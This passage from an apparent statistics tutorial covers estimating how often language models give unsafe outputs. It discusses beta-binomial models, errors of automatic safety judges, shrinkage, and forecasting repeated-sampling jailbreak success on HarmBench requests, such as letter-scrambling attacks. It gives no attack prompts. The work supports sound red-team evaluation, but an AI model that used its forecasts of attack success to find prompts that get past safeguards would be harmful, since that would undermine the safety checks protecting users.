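Public safety benchmarks often don't allow this. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, mostly short, repetitive requests in English. Researchers often test subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts without explaining well how they chose them. Even if a model always gives the same output to a given prompt, 75 failures among 150 prompts leave a 95% interval of 42% to 58% for the failure rate. Near-copies of a prompt also add less information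 than the formula assumes.

Some prompts have no clear right answer. Beyer and colleagues mention drug questions in the AdvBench benchmark about acts that are illegal only in some places. If labelers disagree about such prompts, θ can look moderate even when the model does the same thing every time.

The evaluator also has to keep the technical settings fixed. When Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, the numerical precision and the filtering of special characters. Removing the system message lowered it to 47%. If the evaluator took half the outputs from each of two such setups, part of the apparent spread between prompts could be a difference between setups.

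### What zero unsafe outputs rule out

For a prompt with no unsafe output in ten, the exact 95% upper limit on θ is the value at which ten safe outputs would still occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − θ)^n = 0.05 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 26% for ten outputs and 3% for a hundred. With many outputs the limit is close to 3/n, so showing that one prompt's θ is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe outputs in a row. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which Beyer and colleagues use for safety tests, has higher upper limits of 31% and 3.6%, because it reserves half of the 5% for errors at the lower end.

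These limits use only the prompt's own outputs. If the evaluator also knows that θ follows Beta(0.2, 3.8), the 95% upper limit for a prompt with no failures in ten drops from 26% to about 7%. The drop comes entirely from the other prompts and the assumed shape of the distribution.

If 2,000 outputs to 2,000 different prompts are all safe, the upper limit for the misbehavior rate is 0.15%. If they come from 200 prompts with ten outputs each, the limit is 1.5% unless the evaluator assumes something about how risk varies across prompts. Without that assumption, each prompt might always fail or never fail, and then nine of its ten outputs would add no information.

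### How judge errors distort a low rate

Evaluators usually want the θ that careful human labelers would find, but they use an automatic judge because it is cheaper. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe outputs that it leaves unflagged.

When unsafe outputs are rare, most of a judge's flags can be false even if its specificity is high. Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity and the true misbehavior rate is 0.1%. Of 10,000 outputs, 10 are unsafe and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 safe ones, so about 92% of its flags are false and the measured rate is about eleven times the true rate. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the general point that a larger sample reduces chance variation but not systematic errors like this one.

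Given the judge's error rates, an evaluator can correct the measured rate. If m is the true misbehavior rate, the expected share of flagged outputs is

flag rate = sensitivity × m + (1 − specificity) × (1 − m)

Solving for m gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

m = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the correct error rates, the correction recovers 0.1% from the measured 1.09%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate those error rates from a sample of human-labeled outputs. The table shows the effect of misjudging the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point.

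| True rate | Flags per 10,000 outputs | False share of flags | Corrected rate, assuming 98.9% specificity | Corrected rate, assuming 99.1% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 545 | 17% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 189 | 52% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 109 | 92% | −0.01% | 0.2% |

The mistake hardly matters at a true rate of 5%, but at 0.1% it is enough to double the estimate or make it negative. If the evaluator estimates specificity from 1,000 outputs known to be safe, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.37 percentage points, nearly four times the 0.1% rate. With 10,000 such outputs, the standard error is still 0.16 percentage points.

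A 2020 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem. According to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), 1.5% of participants tested positive with a test whose false-positive rate was about 0.5%. The posterior distribution of the infection rate had a second peak at zero, because test errors alone could plausibly explain the positives. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that nearly all methods gave confidence intervals that included zero when they estimated specificity from 371 known negatives.

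Language-model evaluations have had even fewer labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on film recommendations from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also fails if the judge misses every defect, because no formula can recover the missed defects from a flag rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

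When unsafe outputs are rare, it is usually better for people to read the flagged outputs. In the example with 10,000 outputs, they would read 109 and find about 9 unsafe. Dividing 9 by 10,000 and then by the 90% sensitivity gives 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. This requires far less labeling than estimating specificity precisely, but the evaluator still needs to know the sensitivity. A random sample of unflagged outputs does little to help estimate it, since only about one in 10,000 is unsafe. Labeled outputs from riskier prompts can supply enough unsafe examples, if the judge is about as sensitive on those prompts.

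A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not carry over to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying one model's error rates to both could reverse their estimated ranking and produce a confidence interval that excluded the true value. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference is too small but has the correct sign.

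Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, held up better with weak judges. It takes the rate of unsafe outputs in a human-labeled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the full test set and on that sample. But at a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about one unsafe output, so this method would also be imprecise.

### How reliable current safety judges are

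Estimates of judge accuracy vary greatly with the outputs tested. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 outputs. A classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark caught 97% of the harmful outputs, and the reported figures imply that it flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful outputs. A low misbehavior rate from one of those three would be weak evidence that the tested model rarely misbehaves.

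The same HarmBench classifier did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a comparison with 6,642 human labels across several attacks and models. In samples where half the outputs were harmful, its accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's answers to unmodified harmful requests and reached 58% on another's. People labeled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged, which excluded plain refusals, a common and easily classified kind of output. The paper's conclusion that safety judges are barely better than a coin flip is therefore too broad. The finding applies to borderline outputs, where a judge's errors matter most.

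*A Coin Flip for Safety* also shows that false flags can change the ranking of attacks. An attack that generates thousands of outputs and keeps any that the judge flags will collect the judge's mistakes along with real failures. On Gemma-3-1B, the attack that looked most successful became the least successful after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. That adjustment is rough, since a prompt with several flags is more likely to have at least one real failure than a prompt with one. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request, which helps if the judge's errors on them are independent.

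### Errors that repeat on the same prompts

If a judge with 99% specificity errs independently on each output, about one in ten safe prompts will get at least one false flag across ten outputs, and usually only one. A judge that flags every safe answer to 1% of prompts and makes no other errors also has 99% overall specificity, but two of the 200 prompts would then have all ten outputs flagged. Beta(0.2, 3.8) would produce such a prompt in only about one in 40 datasets of this size. These two prompts would appear to be the riskiest in the set, and errors of this kind would nearly double the variance of apparent risk between prompts.

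Sampling more outputs from a prompt doesn't help distinguish judge errors from misbehavior, because repeated judgments only measure the chance that an output gets flagged. If the judge wrongly flags every output from a harmless prompt, the data are the same as for a prompt that always fails. This could easily happen with questions about poisons or weapons, where a correct, harmless answer contains alarming words.

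There is good evidence that judge errors cluster. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge checked answers against 130 question-specific checklist lines, and five lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same judge repeatedly which of two responses was better. They modeled its errors with a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of a correct vote varies between items. The correlation between errors on repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Taking the majority of five votes raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

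Using several different judges helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information on 1,000 items as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines the most confident errors of a different type of automatic grader. On those cases, language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as the grader in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from their usual error rates.

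The pattern also appears in safety judging. Three judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that all the other judges had mislabeled. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Agreement between automatic judges is therefore weak evidence that a high-count prompt is dangerous. The paper suggests keeping only the 41 kinds of request that the judges handled best, which raised their average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. But this changes the population, and the omitted requests may carry different risks.

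### Modeling the judge and the prompts together

Instead of correcting the average afterwards, an analyst can include judge errors in the hierarchical model. For prompt i, the chance of a flag becomes

sensitivity × θᵢ + (1 − specificityᵢ) × (1 − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ comes from the common risk distribution, and specificity can also vary between prompts around a common average. The analyst fits these together to the judge's flags and to human labels for some of the same outputs. Each prompt's estimate then includes the uncertainty about the judge, and estimated rates can't be negative.

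*Skewed Score* (2025) takes a related approach with Bayesian generalized linear models, which add up effects on a transformed scale such as the log-odds of a flag. One coefficient can represent the difference between a human and an automatic grader, as the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains. Other terms can capture differences between graders, differences between items, or a judge's preference for long answers. The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover known effects but not how well it works on real safety judges.

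The human labels are essential because, with flags alone, ten flags in ten samples could mean that θᵢ is near 1 or that specificityᵢ is near 0, and only the priors would favor one over the other. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), which uses a COVID-19 antibody survey, warns that adjusting for many characteristics with weak priors can bias the estimated infection rate when the test is imperfect. An evaluator who gives each topic, language and prompt its own effect should therefore check on simulated data that the model recovers a known misbehavior rate.

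Labels from many prompts are more useful for this model than many labels from a few prompts, because they show how much the judge's errors vary between prompts. In the invented dataset, the judge in the table above would flag about 109 of the 2,000 outputs, few enough for people to read them all. The labelers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. In the study of film and product recommendations, the labeling form displayed them, and the paper acknowledges that this may have biased the human labels towards the judge's verdicts.

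## Fitting a beta-binomial model to sparse counts

Suppose the 200 prompts in the invented dataset give the following counts, with 97 unsafe outputs in total.

| Unsafe outputs in 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 150 | 27 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The evaluator sees only this table and has to estimate α and β, whose true values are 0.2 and 3.8.

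### The likelihood of a count

If θ were known, the binomial formula would give the chance of k unsafe outputs in n. Since it isn't, the model averages that chance over the beta distribution:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β)

B(a, b) is the beta function, the area under the curve θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1) between 0 and 1. Averaging over θ removes it from the formula, so the probability of each count depends directly on α and β. The likelihood of the whole table is the product of P(k) over all 200 prompts.

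Following a prompt one output at a time gives the same probabilities. If i of its first j outputs were unsafe, the chance that the next one is unsafe is (α + i) / (α + β + j). With the true parameters, an unsafe first output raises the chance that the second is unsafe from 5% to 24%.

Two other numbers describe the model more conveniently than α and β. The mean m = α / (α + β) is the misbehavior rate, and the intraclass correlation ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1) measures how much prompts differ. In these terms, as *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* sets out, the variance of a prompt's count is

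n × m × (1 − m) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The last factor is the excess over a binomial count. It is 2.8 for ten outputs and ρ = 0.2.

Even a small ρ matters when each group has many observations. Young-Xu and Chan (2008), in *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, combined 41 groups of patients from studies of oral antifungal drugs, whose adverse-event rates ranged from 0% to 13.89%. They fitted α = 1.24 and β = 34.73, so ρ was only 0.027, and estimated an overall rate of 3.44% with a standard error of 0.59 percentage points. *Generalized Empirical Bayes Modeling via Frequentist Goodness of Fit* reports that assuming the same rate for all 41 groups gives an estimate of 3.7% with a standard error of 0.34 points, which is little more than half of what it should be.

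### Estimation by moments and by maximum likelihood

The *method of moments* chooses α and β so that the model's mean and variance match the data. Here the mean is 97 / 2,000, or 4.85%. The spread comes from pairs of outputs to the same prompt. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, so the dataset has 9,000, and in 90 of them (1.0%) both outputs are unsafe. If every prompt had the same θ, only 0.24% would be. The excess gives

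ρ = (0.0100 − 0.0024) / (0.0485 × 0.9515) = 0.166

so α + β = 1/ρ − 1 = 5.0, with α = 0.24 and β = 4.8.

This calculation needs no special software, but it depends heavily on a few prompts. The two prompts with six unsafe outputs supply 30 of the 90 unsafe pairs. Without those two, the estimate of α + β would rise from 5.0 to 7.4.

*Maximum likelihood* chooses the α and β that make the whole table most probable. No formula gives these values, but a standard optimizer finds them almost instantly. For these counts, they are α = 0.242 and β = 4.76, nearly the same as the method-of-moments estimates. The curvature of the likelihood around its peak shows how precise the estimates are.

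| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior rate, α / (α + β) | 4.8% | 3.4% to 6.3% | 5% |
| Prior strength, α + β | 5.0 | 2.9 to 8.7 | 4 |
| α | 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.39 | 0.2 |

The data determine the mean much more precisely than they determine the prior strength. Errors in α and β have a correlation of about 0.8, so separate intervals for α and β make the mean look less certain than it is.

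### Unequal numbers of outputs

If prompts have different numbers of outputs, the likelihood uses each prompt's own n. A prompt with more outputs gets more weight, but less than proportionally. The best weight for estimating the mean is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). With ρ = 0.2, a prompt with 100 outputs gets only 1.35 times the weight of a prompt with ten, because all 100 outputs still come from a single prompt.

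The likelihood remains valid even when earlier results determine which prompts to sample further. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) sampled next from the problem with the fewest successes, breaking ties by fewest attempts. Because this rule depends only on outcomes already seen, it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β, so the same values still maximize it. However, the share of successes among all outputs would underestimate the average success rate across problems, because most of the outputs would come from the hardest problems.

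### Why a beta fit to raw rates goes wrong

The raw rates k/n vary more than θ does, because they include the chance variation from having only ten outputs per prompt. Fitting a beta distribution directly to the 200 raw rates therefore overstates the spread of θ. In the invented dataset, matching their mean and variance gives α + β = 3.0 instead of 5.0. Even with unlimited prompts, at ten outputs each, this method would give α + β = 2.6 and α = 0.13, when the true values are 4 and 0.2.

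Fitting the raw rates by maximum likelihood fails if any prompt has a raw rate of zero, as 150 of the 200 prompts do here. The log-likelihood then contains the term (α − 1) × log(0), which is infinite whenever α is below 1, so there is no best fit. Replacing the zeros with a small number allows a fit, but the choice of number largely determines the answer. Using 0.1% gives α = 0.25, while using one in a million gives α = 0.10. The beta-binomial likelihood avoids this problem because it treats 0 in 10 as a count that many values of θ could produce.

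*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) avoided the zeros differently, by sorting raw rates into bins and fitting a beta distribution to the number in each bin. Kazdan and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 simulated problems with 100 attempts each, whose success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The binned fit put too much weight near zero, while the beta-binomial fit stayed close to the true distribution. On real data, the binned method consistently underestimated success after many attempts.

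### Plugging in the fitted values or averaging over them

Once α and β have been estimated, the simplest way to estimate each prompt's rate of unsafe outputs is to treat the fitted values as exact. This *plug-in* method, also called empirical Bayes, gives a prompt with k unsafe outputs out of ten the posterior Beta(0.242 + k, 14.76 − k).

| Unsafe outputs in 10 | Posterior mean of θ | Plug-in 95% interval |
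|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0% to 11% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.4% to 26% |
| 2 | 15% | 2% to 36% |
| 3 | 22% | 5% to 45% |
| 4 | 28% | 9% to 53% |
| 5 | 35% | 14% to 60% |
| 6 | 42% | 19% to 66% |

These intervals are slightly too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty about α and β. A *fully Bayesian* fit gives α and β a prior distribution and calculates their posterior distribution from the counts. It then averages each prompt's posterior for θ over this distribution. The resulting variance is the average variance of θ when α and β are fixed, plus the variance of the posterior mean as α and β change. The plug-in method leaves out the second term.

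With 200 prompts, this omission hardly affects individual estimates. Including the second part raises the standard deviation from about 12.3 to 12.8 percentage points for a prompt with six unsafe outputs, and the change is negligible for a prompt with none. With only 20 prompts and the same proportions, the interval for the prior strength would run from about 0.9 to 29, and the estimates for single prompts would depend much more on which value the analyst plugged in.

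The baseball example in the Stan tutorial, which has 18 players, shows that fixing the prior strength at a point estimate slightly understates uncertainty. The fully Bayesian fit gave the prior strength an 80% interval from about 25 to 211. Roberto Clemente's estimated batting average would be about .35 with a prior strength of 25 and about .29 with 211. Fixing the prior strength at its median of 64 gives an 80% interval of .27 to .38 for his average, while the full fit gave .26 to .39.

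The omission matters far more for forecasts about the population. For example, the plug-in method gives a single figure for the share of prompts that would fail within 1,000 attempts, with no measure of uncertainty unless the analyst adds one.

A fully Bayesian fit also takes little computation. Averaging out θ leaves only α and β, so an analyst can calculate the posterior on a two-dimensional grid. The Stan program instead samples θ for every player together with the prior strength. Its first run gave warnings about sampling problems, which a smaller step size fixed.

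### Priors on the mean and the prior strength

Priors are easier to choose for the mean and the prior strength, α + β, than for α and β directly. The Stan tutorial uses a uniform prior for the mean and a Pareto prior for the prior strength, with a minimum of 1 and a density proportional to (α + β)^(−2.5). *You won’t believe these stunning transformations* (2015), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, discusses a textbook example about tumors in rats that sets priors on the mean and on (α + β)^(−1/2). The second quantity is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of θ, so a prior on it directly describes how much the units differ.

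The tutorial's Pareto prior is a poor default for safety data. Its median is 1.6, and it gives values above 7.4 a 5% chance. In the invented dataset it would lower the estimate of α + β from 5.0 to roughly 4.4, which is tolerable. But it excludes values below 1, which rules out two of the twelve fits that Feng and colleagues report, with prior strengths of 0.60 and 0.65. The other ten range from 1.8 to 16.7. A log-normal prior with a median of about 3.5 and most of its weight between 0.5 and 25 would cover all twelve. Those fits come from attacks on two models, though, so an evaluator studying ordinary use should make the prior wider.

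A uniform prior on the mean assigns a 50% probability to a mean misbehavior rate above 50%, which is implausible for a deployed model. This does little harm when the data contain 97 unsafe outputs, but a prior that favors low rates is better when there are only one or two.

A completely flat prior on the prior strength, α + β, makes the posterior improper, meaning that its probabilities can't add up to 1. As α + β grows, the beta-binomial model approaches an ordinary binomial model, so the likelihood levels off instead of falling to zero. A flat prior then gives unlimited total weight to large values. Course slides from UC Irvine (2019) warn that such priors need careful checking. Software may still print plausible-looking numbers from an improper posterior.

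### When few prompts show any unsafe output

Suppose 197 of the 200 prompts gave no unsafe output and three gave one each. The misbehavior rate is about 0.15%, but no prompt gave a pair of unsafe outputs. The method of moments then gives a slightly negative ρ, which is impossible in this model. Maximum likelihood pushes α + β towards infinity, so the fitted model assigns every prompt the same θ of 0.15%.

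The counts give that result little support, despite its apparent precision. They are only about five times less probable under a distribution with α + β = 4 and α = 0.011, which is too small a difference to reject that distribution at the usual 5% level. Under both distributions, about 1.5% of prompts fail at least once in ten attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, 78% of prompts fail at least once if every prompt has θ = 0.15%, compared with only 6% under the other distribution.

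With counts this sparse, a fully Bayesian forecast depends mostly on the prior for α + β. The evaluator should report forecasts under several reasonable priors, or collect more outputs from the three prompts that failed. If those prompts fail again at a rate of 0.15%, the risk is probably spread evenly across prompts, whereas a rate of 20% would show that it is concentrated. When no prompt fails, the data provide no information about the spread, so any estimate of it comes entirely from the prior.

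### The success rate after N attempts

A prompt with a known θ gives N safe outputs in a row with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the beta distribution multiplies its density by (1 − θ)^N, which simply replaces β with β + N. The success rate after N attempts is therefore

1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The ratio of beta functions is the share of prompts that have not yet failed, and it equals the product of factors used earlier for the three populations. For large N it is close to

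Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. How fast the success rate approaches 100% thus depends on α. With α = 1, ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many unbroken prompts. With α = 0.2, they leave 63% as many.

The results of long campaigns depend mainly on low-risk prompts. After 1,000 attempts, nearly every prompt with θ above 1% has failed, so later failures depend on how many prompts have θ around 0.1% or lower. In a beta distribution, the share of prompts with θ below a small value x is proportional to x^α. A prompt typically survives N attempts only if its θ is not much above 1/N, so the surviving share falls as N^(−α). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that the same rate holds for any distribution whose density near zero is proportional to θ^(α − 1), whatever its shape elsewhere.

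The next table compares three forecasts based on the counts above with the population's true success rates. The simplest forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − k/n)^N over the raw rates k/n.

| Attempts per prompt | Raw rates | Beta fitted to raw rates | Beta-binomial fit | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| 100 | 25% | 42% | 54% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 58% | 73% | 68% |
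| 10,000 | 25% | 70% | 85% | 80% |

The raw-rate forecast cannot exceed 25%, because it assigns zero risk to the 150 prompts with no unsafe output. The beta fitted to raw rates gives a closer forecast, but it is still too low because overstating the spread makes α too low. The beta-binomial forecast is too high here because the estimate of α was, by chance, 0.24 instead of 0.2. At 1,000 attempts, its approximate 95% interval is 55% to 84%, which includes the true 68%. More prompts would narrow this interval but would not remove the bias of the other two methods.

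A small error in α has a much larger effect on the estimated number of attempts needed to break a given share of prompts. For 95%, the fitted values give about 1 million attempts per prompt, and the true values give about 11 million.

### How well the forecasts work on real attacks

Feng and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on their 159 HarmBench requests. They ran three attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B and scored the outputs with two judges, which made twelve combinations. For each combination, they ran every request 10,000 times to establish the true success rate after up to 1,000 attempts. They then predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts from a sample of only 100 of those runs per request.

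Their preferred estimator starts from the success rate observed after n attempts and uses the fitted α only to extend it:

success rate after N = 1 − (1 − success rate after n) × (n/N)^α

The unbroken share is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −α at both n and N, so the constant cancels and β is no longer needed. The fitted model's mean error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the raw-rate method. Some of the twelve were easy. In one, every request had failed well before 1,000 attempts, and both methods correctly predicted 100%. But the fitted model did much better in harder cases. For the learned attacker against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate under one judge was 75.2%. The fitted model predicted 74.3%, and the raw-rate method predicted 63.4%.

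Ten outputs per request were enough for shorter forecasts. In one combination, the true success rate after 50 attempts was 93.3%. The model predicted 93.1% from ten outputs per request, while raw rates gave 70.6%. Errors rose only moderately with fewer requests, from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

The forecasts still tended to be too low, which is the worse direction of error for a safety evaluation. Of the twelve predictions at 1,000 attempts, nine fell below the true rate and two were above it. The largest error was for attacks on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly changed the letters of a request, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate and leave its cause to future work.

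One possible cause is that fewer real prompts have θ near zero than a beta distribution implies. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) fitted several models to 100 attempts on each of 400 harmful prompts and extended the forecasts to 10,000 attempts. On two Qwen models, the beta forecast of the surviving share was typically off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. A log-normal model, which has fewer prompts with extremely low θ, was off by a factor of about 1.2. Biroli also found that the exponent rose with N instead of staying at a fixed α. In any finite set of prompts, the power law must eventually end, because the last surviving prompt fails at its own constant rate.

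The N^(−α) formula also requires N to be much larger than β. Feng and colleagues put the error below about 1% for 20 or more attempts when α is below 1 and β is below 2, which they describe as common. But in their fits, β exceeds 2 in eight of the twelve combinations and reaches 16. The exact ratio of beta functions is just as easy to compute and avoids this approximation error.

The forecast's confidence interval includes only the uncertainty in α and treats the observed success rate after n attempts as exact. This is reasonable when forecasting for the same 159 requests, as the test did. The interval should be wider for new requests from the same population, because a different sample of 159 would have given a different observed success rate.

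## What shrinkage gains and what it hides

Partial pooling makes estimates for a set of prompts more accurate on average, but less accurate for some prompts, including the most dangerous ones. Both effects follow from the formula for a single prompt's estimate.

### The estimate as a weighted average

The partially pooled estimate for a prompt with k unsafe outputs in n is its posterior mean, which is a weighted average of the prompt's raw rate and the group mean m:

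(α + k) / (α + β + n) = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × m, where w = n / (n + α + β)

With the true parameters of the invented dataset, α + β is 4, so the weight on the raw rate is 10/14, or 71%. This weight reproduces the partially pooled estimates given earlier, such as 0.29 × 5% = 1.4% for a prompt with no unsafe outputs in ten.

The weight depends on n but not on k, so every prompt with ten outputs moves the same fraction of the way towards 5%. A single output gets a weight of 20%, and a hundred get 96%. This weighting is useful when prompts have different numbers of outputs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), for example, describes evaluations that stop sampling a prompt once its results look consistent, and uses partial pooling to keep the overall estimates stable as sample sizes become uneven.

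### The average gain

The expected squared error of a raw rate is θ(1 − θ)/n, which averages 0.0038 over the invented population. Shrinkage lowers this average to 0.0027, a 29% reduction. The reduction equals 1 − w, the weight on the group mean, so it would be 80% with one output per prompt and 4% with a hundred. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, for a wider class of models, the best estimate pools more when each group's own data are noisy compared with the differences between groups.

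Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, measured the gain on a real language model. Their training method needs the average reward for each math problem but has to estimate it from only a few answers. They generated 128 answers per problem to find nearly exact averages, then compared estimates from smaller samples against them. Shrinking towards the average of the whole batch reduced squared error by 39% with two answers per problem, 25% with four and 13% with eight. For the invented dataset, the formula gives reductions of 67%, 50% and 33% at the same sample sizes. The gains were smaller on the math problems because success rates varied more between problems, so the batch average was less informative about any single problem.

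Their method sets the weight on the batch average without assuming a beta distribution. The weight is the chance variance of a raw rate divided by the total variance of the raw rates. In the invented dataset, the weight is 0.0038 / 0.0133, the same 29% as before.

### The prompts that lose

For a prompt with a given θ, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

w² × θ(1 − θ)/n + (1 − w)² × (θ − m)²

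The first term is chance variation, which shrinkage roughly halves here. The second is bias, which grows with the prompt's distance from the group mean. For a prompt with θ = 60%, the shrunken estimate averages 44%. Its expected squared error is 0.037, compared with 0.024 for the raw rate.

*Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which uses the same formula to estimate how reliably an AI agent's skills work, notes that shrinkage helps over a middle range of probabilities, but raw rates can do better near 0 and 1 when the prior fits badly. In the invented dataset, the prior is exactly right, yet raw rates still do better for prompts with a failure probability below about 0.4% or above 43%. About 90 of the 200 prompts are below 0.4%, but shrinkage adds little error to their estimates, since a prompt that never fails gets an estimate of 1.4% instead of zero. Shrinkage can add much more error for the roughly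 three prompts above 43%, since a prompt that always fails gets an estimate of 73%.

The same thing happened with the baseball averages. On the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used, Stein's method reduced the total squared error for the 18 players from 17.56 to 5.01. But they warn that the expected error for a single player can be about k/4 times that of the raw average, where k is the number of players. Their method shrank Roberto Clemente's .400 to .290, further than the beta model in the Stan tutorial did, and he went on to hit .346. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) notes that the classical guarantee covers the total error over three or more quantities, but generally not the error in any particular one.

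For a prompt with six unsafe outputs in ten, 44% is still a reasonable estimate, because θ averages 44% among all prompts with that count. Only about a third of them have a θ above 50%. The estimate is too low for prompts whose θ is 60%, but we can't identify those prompts from the count alone.

### When average accuracy is the wrong goal

Squared error penalizes an estimate that is ten points too high as much as one that is ten points too low. Averaging it over 200 prompts also gives little weight to the three or so most dangerous ones. For an operator, underestimating a prompt's risk may be much worse than overestimating it. Reviewing a harmless prompt might waste a few minutes, while a missed dangerous prompt can keep producing harmful answers for months.

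Suppose an operator blocks every prompt with an estimate above 50%. With raw rates, a prompt is blocked if at least six of its ten outputs are unsafe, which has a 63% chance of happening when θ = 60%. With shrunken estimates, blocking requires at least seven unsafe outputs, and the chance falls to 38%. A limit designed for raw rates, or for θ itself, is therefore more lenient when applied to shrunken estimates. The operator can correct for this by lowering the limit to 40%, because shrinkage doesn't change the order of prompts that have the same number of outputs.

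An *asymmetric loss* adjusts the estimate by penalizing errors in one direction more than errors in the other. If it penalizes each percentage point of underestimation nine times as much as a point of overestimation, the best estimate is the 90th percentile of the posterior, because 9 / (9 + 1) is 90%.

| Unsafe outputs in 10 | Raw rate | Posterior mean | Estimate when underestimation costs nine times as much |
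|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 22.9% | 37.7% |

These higher estimates can be used to decide which prompts to treat cautiously, but not to forecast, because over the whole dataset they would average about 10%, twice the true misbehavior rate. They also depend on the cost ratio, which the operator has to choose and defend.

### Why a histogram of the estimates is too narrow

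Evaluators often plot the estimates for all prompts to show how risk is distributed. The spread in this plot is too narrow if they use shrunken estimates and too wide if they use raw rates.

| | Raw rates | Shrunken estimates | True θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Prompts below 1% | 152 | 0 | 110 |
| Prompts above 25% | 13 | 7 | 11 |

The variance of θ is 0.0095, and chance variation raises the variance of the raw rates to 0.0133. The posterior means have a variance of only 0.0068, because each one averages over all the values that θ could have given the count. The other 0.0027 is the average posterior variance, which a histogram of the shrunken estimates leaves out.

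*Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2025) traces the mistake back to at least 1940, when the astronomer Arthur Eddington complained that colleagues were using corrected measurements of individual stars to describe how the true values were distributed. Louis analyzed the problem in 1984 and proposed estimates with the right spread. The 2025 paper also gives a recent example from a marketing experiment. The shrunken estimates suggested that promotional emails increased website visits in almost every group of customers, but the estimated common distribution indicated that they reduced visits in a sizable fraction of the groups.

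A safety report could mislead in the same way. A reader who counts shrunken estimates above 25% would find seven risky prompts when there are about eleven. The same reader would find no estimates below 1%, although more than half the prompts are that safe.

### Estimates that keep the right spread

To see how risk is distributed, the evaluator can plot the estimated common distribution instead of the individual estimates. With the true parameters, this distribution gives 11 prompts above 25%. Adding up each prompt's posterior probability that its θ exceeds 25% gives the same number. However, the distribution doesn't show which prompts are risky, and its accuracy depends on the fitted α and β and on the assumed shape.

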